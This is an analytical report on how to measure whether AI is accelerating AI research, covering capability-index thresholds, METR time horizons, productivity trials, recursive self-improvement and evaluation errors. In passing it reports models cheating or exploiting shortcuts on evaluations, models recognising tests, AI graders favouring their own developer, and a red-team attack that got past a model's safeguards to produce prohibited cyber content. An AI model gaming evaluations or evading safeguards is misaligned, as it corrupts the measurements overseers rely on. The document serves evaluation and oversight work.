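Progress at five times the baseline rate for three months (¼ year) gives (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year of ordinary progress. Progress at twice the baseline rate for a year also gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year. The two results match only if "several months" means three. If OpenAI meant six, its rule would require two extra years.

OpenAI's rule requires the extra year of progress in a quarter of the time, so only a more capable research system would meet it. Anterola and colleagues adopt it for that reason, since a company that already accepts a threshold at double the pace should not object to a common one that triggers later. But a developer could then pass Anthropic's threshold well before the common one required any action.

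To test for a crossing, an evaluator compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

C is a model's capability score and t is its release date. A frontier model here is one that scores higher than every model the company released before it. The threshold is crossed if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the two releases are at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, the evaluator compares the new model with the most recent frontier model that is at least three months older.

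### What the index measures

Anterola and colleagues recommend using scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is also behind the estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI requires at least four results per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, and places all the models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. In its September 2026 data, the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

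Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Five times that rate would be 17.5 points in three months. By comparison, the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026, took the industry about 13 months.

Dividing one rate by another assumes that a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130, which nobody can check directly. Anterola and colleagues note that the scores follow a remarkably straight line over time, which makes it convenient to use the index to spot a change of pace. They also argue that a benchmark can miss important abilities and still be useful, because the rule depends only on the speed of improvement, not the level.

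There is some evidence against that argument. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more relevant here because it addresses the speed of progress rather than the level reached. It reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If benchmarks exaggerated progress by a constant factor, the ratio of new pace to old would be unaffected, but a growing exaggeration would inflate it. However, Naam's data cover only a few months, and there is no comparable record from 2024 to serve as a baseline.

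### Did Mythos Preview cross the threshold?

Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's previous frontier model, Opus 4.6, was only 61 days old, so they compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 on 24 November 2025.

r = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year

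Their baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), released 357 days apart, which gives 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross the threshold. Since both gains are 16 points, the ratio equals 357 days divided by 134. It would be 3.29 if measured from Opus 4.6, but the three-month condition rules that model out.

The pace was still above the doubling in Anthropic's wording. At the baseline rate, Anthropic would have gained about 6 points in those 134 days, so about 10 of the 16 points were extra. Either company's rule requires a full year of extra progress, or 16.4 points, and Mythos Preview reached about 61% of that. At the same pace, reaching the full amount would have taken about 220 days in total. Whether Anthropic's condition was met therefore depends on whether four and a half months at more than double the baseline pace is enough,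 or whether the extra year must actually accumulate. Anthropic also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling.

The scores are approximate because Anterola and colleagues took them from the PDF of the system card. An error of one point in the Mythos score would move the ratio by about 0.17, too little to change the verdict.

### The same calculation on Epoch AI's index

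Anthropic builds its version of the index from its own selection of benchmarks, and says that its scores aren't directly comparable with those on Epoch AI's public index. The choice of benchmarks noticeably affects the measured acceleration. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released 73 days apart, Anthropic's index rose by 7 points and Epoch AI's by 5. Relative to each index's own baseline trend, Anthropic's pace of improvement had more than doubled on its own index (2.1 times) but not on Epoch AI's (1.6 times).

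Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview. The next model in that line, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026. That is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6, which was released 124 days earlier. The gain works out to 22 points a year, about 1.4 times the pace from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index.

The margin of error is large. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 153.3 to 156.6 for Opus 4.6. If the two errors were independent, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1, even with the baseline treated as exact. Short periods make this worse, because an error of 3 points over three months becomes an error of 12 points a year. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models,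 and a rule that depends on the difference between two scores needs both.

Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, gives a newer frontier score of 174. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with three earlier OpenAI models and three possible baselines, on the assumption that this score is Astra's. OpenAI launched Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

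| Earlier model | Days between releases | Points gained | Points a year | Ratio, baseline of 6 | Ratio, baseline of 14 | Ratio, baseline of 18.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (166) | 75 | 8 | 39 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (162) | 131 | 12 | 33 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 208 | 12.3 | 22 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-6 Astra is too recent to use under the three-month condition. GPT-5.6 Sol is old enough, but it scored 161.1 in the September table, 0.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. It therefore wasn't a frontier model by the proposal's definition, and the evaluator would have to go back to April. This gap is well within the margin of error, yet it determines whether OpenAI's pace was 33 points a year or 22.

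The result is similar if the 174 belongs to Claude Fable 5.2 instead. Anthropic had launched that model by about 10 November, when Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* covered it. The pace since Fable 5 in June would then be about 27 points a year, 1.8 times Anthropic's baseline on the public index.

These figures mix two editions of the index. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's September table gives it 126, so some of the apparent rise to 174 may come from re-estimated scores. A score of 174 would also be less surprising than it looks, because the trend line Epoch AI fitted in September predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174.

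### How the baseline decides the verdict

The three baselines in the table come from different periods and groups of models. The lowest, six points a year, is Epoch AI's trend for models that don't reason at length before answering, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The middle one, 14 points, is Epoch AI's trend since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The highest, 18.6 points, is OpenAI's pace in 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo in January to o1 in December. Measured from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newest model, the pace of progress would be more than five times the lowest baseline, which is over the threshold, but less than twice the highest.

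Anterola and colleagues leave this choice open, suggesting either 2018–2024, which Anthropic specified in its policy up to version 3.0, or 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses. They expect the longer period to give a more precise trend and the shorter one a somewhat steeper one. For OpenAI the difference is larger than that. Its score rose by 9.3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, half the pace of 2024 alone.

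The data also don't go back far enough to cover the longer period. Epoch AI's current trend uses only models released since 2023. For its earlier analysis of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI added a score for GPT-3.5, which extended the series back to March 2022.

METR's time horizons show the same problem on a different scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. These horizons have grown exponentially, doubling every 207 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

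| Baseline period | Doubling time | Doubling time at five times the pace | Growth needed in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 41 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 26 days | 11-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 18 days | 35-fold |

If a model could handle two-hour tasks, its successor three months later would need to handle nine-hour tasks to cross the threshold with the longest baseline, or 70-hour tasks with the shortest. Against the longest baseline, the pace since 2024 is already 2.3 times the trend, so a company that measured time horizons against the 2019–2025 average would have met a twofold rule without any further acceleration.

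There is a good argument for an early baseline. Anthropic's threshold compares progress with what would have happened without significant AI contributions to the research, and a more recent baseline may already include more of those contributions. But early ECI data are sparse, and the low figure of 6 points a year excludes a real change in the technology, the arrival of reasoning models. The increase from 6 to 14 points a year coincided with that change and is itself more than a doubling.

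Anterola and colleagues are right that the period has to stay fixed, whichever one regulators choose. Suppose the pace of progress doubled every year and evaluators always compared it with the year before. The ratio would be 2 each time and never reach 5, although after three years progress would be eight times as fast as at the start. It would be safest to publish r₀ as a number before the next models come out, so that nobody can choose the period after seeing the scores.

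### Why time horizons have reached their limit

Time horizons are appealing for this purpose because hours of human work mean more to most people than index points. Anterola and colleagues consider them as an alternative to the ECI but note that they were close to saturation by May 2026.

To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the model solves most short tasks and fails most long ones. When it solves nearly everything, the crossing point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where the estimate depends on a few results. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

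METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon range from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. The upper figure is about 25 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The threshold under the fivefold rule is 15 months' worth of progress in three months, so the decision about how to score cheating could account for most of an apparent crossing or hide most of a real one.

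Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create, and someone has to establish how long a human takes to do them. The ECI avoids the problem as long as some of its benchmarks remain unsaturated, and Epoch AI can keep adding harder ones.

Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity over time of its base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does. But it wouldn't reflect improvements from later training, including much of what makes reasoning models better, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the base model.

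### Release dates and changing benchmarks

A developer can change the result by choosing when to release a model. If Anthropic had released the same Mythos Preview model 45 days later, the gap from Opus 4.5 would have been 179 days and the ratio 1.99, just short of a doubling. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say the calculation would ideally use the date a model became available inside the company, but that date is often secret, so external auditors may have to observe capability levels as they develop.

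This seems to matter for automated research. A company could use its best model to speed up its own work for months without releasing it, or never release it, and the formula would then have no score or date for the model that mattered most. A rule requiring companies to report a score within a few weeks of first internal use would close most of that gap, though someone would still have to verify the date.

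Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the choice of benchmarks also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The 6 points between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equal about five months of progress at the recent rate. Adding a few mathematics benchmarks to the index could therefore make OpenAI appear to speed up relative to Anthropic.

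Anterola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the slope of the index does not depend much on which benchmarks it includes, but they accept that each addition needs its own check. Scores can also depend on the software around a model and on how much computing power it may use per question. If newer models benefit more from both, a standard test will understate how much better they are. Evaluators could limit these problems by scoring the old and new models on the same edition of the index, with the same settings, and recalculating the baseline from that edition, though this would not remove faulty questions from the benchmarks.

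### A rule that triggers late

The most serious objection is that the rule takes effect only after the acceleration has happened. A model's score reflects research done before that model existed. By the time the model crosses the threshold, the company has made progress in three months that would ordinarily take at least 15, and it has a stronger model to help with the next round of research.

Anterola and colleagues concede that the rule is backward-looking, but argue that this makes it conservative, so every company should be willing to accept it as a minimum. That is a good argument that companies could agree on the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would protect anyone. If automated research began to accelerate itself, a threshold that needs three months of data might not trigger until most of the time for preparing safeguards had passed.

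Anthropic's wording is better in this respect, because its threshold applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubled pace. An expectation is harder for outsiders to check, but it lets a developer act on internal evidence before the index moves. OpenAI's lower level for AI research also provides an earlier signal, since it depends on what a model can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets this level. The model's pace on the public index was at most 2.4 times the baseline trend of 14 points a year, less than half of what the common threshold requires.

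Evaluators could use the equation for extra progress to get an earlier warning from the index. They would add up all progress above a fixed trend and require stronger safeguards in stages, for example at half an extra year and then at a full one. Mythos Preview, at 61%, would have triggered the first stage on Anthropic's index. A steady pace of 1.5 times trend, which neither company's rule would ever detect, would reach the first stage after one year and the second after two. The result would still depend on the baseline, but no longer on whether the progress came in one three-month burst.

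## Attribution: how much progress is due to automated research

Anterola and colleagues wrote their five-times rule for a model "causing" AI progress to speed up, but their three-step test only measures the pace of progress and compares it with a trend. Attributing an acceleration to AI also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution.

Four quantities are easy to confuse here, and Anthropic has figures for all of them.

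| Quantity | What it measures | Recent figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the company's new code Claude writes | More than 80% |
| Share of tasks led | How much research work Claude mostly completes by itself, under supervision | 26% (August 2026) |
| Speed-up of a researcher | How much more people get done with AI than without it | About 12 times (informal staff polls, October 2026) |
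| Speed-up of progress | How much faster the models improve than they used to | About 1.9 times (since October 2025) |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the last of these. The other three can rise a long way without moving it much.

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

If AI makes 80% of a 100-hour research project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the rest would still take 20 hours, so the project could never be more than five times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

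The volume of code is a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic reported that the code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that this doesn't mean eight times the research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needed the same mix of coding and other work, instant coding would only double both the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people now write much more code for each result, unless AI has sped up the rest of their work too. The extra code may be useful, for example if it lets them test more ideas, but it is probably worth less per line.

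Faster research doesn't speed up progress in proportion either, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power (compute). Suppose again that a normal year triples both compute and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. If AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year while compute still triples, for a 27-fold gain. That is three threefold steps instead of two, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. AI would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. If the 3.6-fold speed-up from the first example carried over completely to algorithms, overall progress would be only 2.3 times as fast.

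### Productivity trials

The most careful measurements of the third quantity come from two randomised trials by METR, both conducted outside AI companies. In the first, whose result is now mainly of historical interest, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

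The follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took only 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. An 18% reduction in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even a 38% reduction means working only about 1.6 times as fast.

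METR considers these numbers unreliable, and most of the problems it describes would make AI look less useful than it is. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

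Suppose AI cuts the time needed for seven tasks by 10% and for three others of the same length by 60%. The average saving is 25%. If developers submit only the first seven tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%, however many developers take part.

Task times were also hard to measure, because a developer who does something else while an AI agent works on a task can't easily say how long that task took.

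*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data using assumptions chosen to favour AI and finds a speed-up of about 20%. Selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap between the trial's result and the much larger gains that people claim. But no reanalysis can show how developers who didn't take part would have performed, and the models have improved considerably since 2025.

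People report far higher gains in surveys. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a gain of around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

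The upward trend is probably real, but the reported levels are hard to trust. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR considered it very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in estimating their own productivity.

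### What Anthropic's index counts

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures the second quantity, the share of research work that AI leads. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction under a person's supervision. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" when the work reaches AL4.

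Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records.

Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise in six months. Still, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might overrate work done by models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. An outsider could test for this bias by having people rate a sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

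Even with perfect ratings, the index wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. It could also be close to 1. For example, people might carry on with their usual 74 tasks and give agents 26 extra ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude would then lead 26% of the work, but people would have saved no time, and the company would gain only the value of the extra tasks.

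### An outside estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the best evidence on the last quantity, the speed-up of progress. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers had access to internal data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

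Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but that the increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

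The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. Progress was therefore about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the share were 50%, the pace without AI would have been 1.45, and progress would have been about 1.3 times as fast with AI as without it.

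Most of that effect seems to come from people using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main cause, although METR saw signs that they will soon matter more. Anthropic's index emphasizes work that Claude leads, so it may miss much of the cause.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring and compute for experiments were already growing before October 2025, so they could have contributed only if they began to grow faster. No public figures show whether they did, though METR may have seen private ones. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. The 80% therefore rests on METR's judgement, which outsiders can't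 check.

The 1.9 itself may also be too high. METR notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, where models may have improved more than elsewhere, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could have been a single jump and the pace otherwise unchanged.

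Including the unreleased models seems right because Anthropic already uses them for its own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic is close to its own threshold of a doubled pace and may have crossed it. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. METR's later estimate is just under 2, with an interval that extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold looks crossed. Whether it has been crossed also depends on how much of the doubling must come from AI. With the 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. On the day METR published, Anthropic's co-founder Sam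 McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a one-off gain from a new tool, or the start of a process in which each model speeds up work on the next. Experts were already divided over this in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, contrasts people who expect full automation and rapid acceleration with others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

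Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the disagreement into a calculation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. For that to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

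The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because, each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient while the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute have also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithmic efficiency on a model's ECI score, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.

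There is almost no direct evidence for the middle number. The condition is met if it exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive. Better algorithms would then raise the next model's ECI score by 15 × 0.065, or about one point, so each point gained would eventually lead to another.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when the evidence for any speed-up of engineers was inconclusive, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They then spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview over those 16 points, which gives about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, each point would lead to about 0.6 of another, so the feedback would add to progress but fade out.

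Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. Making staff more productive also raises total research output by a smaller percentage, because staff are only one input. For both reasons, the feedback is probably weaker than 9%.

But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably grown during that time. The polls suggest that staff productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. If it did, the recent figure would be above 15% per point unless the new model scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the new model's score, and the polls are weak evidence.

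The bar is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the bar to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would clear. The bar could also be higher than they calculate, because research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet strong enough is a reasonable reading of thin data, but using the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

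### Compute as a bottleneck

The most serious reason to doubt a runaway acceleration is that research needs experiments, which require compute. A model that produces ten times as many ideas won't help much if a company can't test more of them than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of released models.

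How much limited compute slows progress depends on whether extra research labour can replace experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Four times the labour with the same compute then doubles output. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute and a company already uses all it has, the extra labour adds no output. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

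Some algorithmic improvements may also help only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency in the first stage of training improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold in small models. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing would get less from automated research than past trends suggest. Progress could also start fast and then level off as it reaches hard limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI that rewrites it.

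However, these limits haven't yet shown up. METR found no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its researchers changed their minds about it several times during the assessment.

Models are also getting better at the parts of research that people expected humans to keep doing. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. On whole projects, Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. A company could therefore greatly speed up the easily checked parts of its research and still have to wait for the rest.

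### The missing data and who could publish them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Outsiders have very little of this evidence.

| Missing data | What is public | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on experiments | An estimate for OpenAI in 2024 | Whether faster researchers run short of experiments |
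| Compute spent running AI for research | OpenAI's statement about 100-fold growth, but no amounts | How much of the research effort AI supplies |
| Staff time | Total headcounts, which have grown two- to threefold a year | Whether hiring explains part of an acceleration |
| Comparison groups inside companies | Apparently none | How much faster researchers work with AI |
| Measurements by outsiders over time | METR's single assessment of one company | Whether AI's share of the acceleration is growing |

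Comparison groups would provide the most valuable evidence, but they are also the hardest to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to measure how far one can replace the other, though they admit this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. A company could also give a new internal model to half its teams a few weeks before the others. This trial would probably understate the model's effect, because teams share code and those still waiting for the model would benefit from the work of those using it.

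Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic has proposed that companies regularly publish figures like these. In its first compute figures, about 6% of the compute for AI research in one week in July went to safety work. The figures don't show how much compute went to experiments or how fast the total is growing, and attributing progress to automated research requires both. Anthropic also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to its data so that they can check these metrics, which could eventually produce a series that doesn't depend on the company's word.

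Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, go further and ask companies to share five categories of information, including the science of AI progress, AI's ability to automate particular research tasks and each company's progress towards automation. But they want this sharing to remain voluntary. They would have Congress require only incident reports, whistleblower protection, and disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research and of the documents that describe how a model should behave.

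The bills they discuss have a similar focus. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The government would learn that a model has this ability, but not how much faster the company's research has become.

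Companies have a real reason to withhold some of this information. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger. Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies probably already know most of the industry's general technical metrics, and that the public's interest in knowing about automation at particular companies outweighs those companies' commercial concerns.

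Yearly totals for research staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI for research would be enough to test whether hiring or spending had sped up at the same time as progress. Publishing these totals would reveal much less to competitors than describing which methods produced the speed-up.

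## Errors that affect measurement in every domain

Tests in cyber, biology and AI research share several kinds of error. Some make a model look less dangerous than it is, and others more dangerous. Knowing the direction of an error helps even when its size is unknown, because a test that underestimates a model's danger can still establish a minimum level of danger.

### Scores that don't track the ability

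A test is valid if its score reflects the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects the two. For capability thresholds, that connection is often weak. OpenAI's High level for AI research describes a model as useful as a mid-career research engineer, while a typical coding benchmark tests whether a model can make one specified change to existing software.

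Models can also get credit without doing the task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, whose initial estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, the difference is more than three months of progress.

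A badly designed test of safeguards can make a model look safer than it is. Business Standard reports that Anthropic criticised single-question tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026, because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. A safeguard that fails on 2% of messages would fail at least once in about a third of 20-message conversations, even if the user learned nothing from the refusals. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

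Automated grading is another source of error. Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. In August it introduced a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. An evaluator would need to compare a sample of automated grades with human ones, even if spotting a dangerous instruction is easier than judging a research proposal.

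Some models can also recognise a test, which, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, could weaken the evidence it provides.

### Weak set-ups

On long tasks, a model depends on its harness, the software that supplies tools, tracks progress and lets the model retry failed steps. Elicitation means choosing the harness, instructions and budget that draw out the model's full ability.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the important parts of earlier work as a task gets longer. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. A small token budget also leads evaluators to underestimate models.

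A weak set-up weakens the evidence from a low score much more than the evidence from a high one. Suppose half of the models tested have a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes 90% of the time with a strong set-up, but only 40% of the time with a weak one. A model without the ability passes 5% of the time with either set-up, perhaps because of a scoring flaw.

| | Strong set-up | Weak set-up |
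|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model that passes has the ability | 95% | 89% |
| Chance that a model that fails has the ability | 10% | 39% |

If a model fails with the weak set-up, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 50% to 39%. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report the score as a lower bound if the model's performance is still improving at the largest feasible budget.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be a serious problem if attempts are cheap. AISI gave a cost of $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that completed The Last Ones 5% of the time would need an average of 20 runs, or $1,700, for each success.

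Elicitation also matters in tests of safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts built a custom harness for the attack and found a single method that produced prohibited cyber content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Simpler prompting could have made the safeguards look stronger. OpenAI, which has an interest in making the point, correctly adds that testers with an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger.

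The most direct way to measure this error is to test the same model with several set-ups. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes such elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

### Faulty tests

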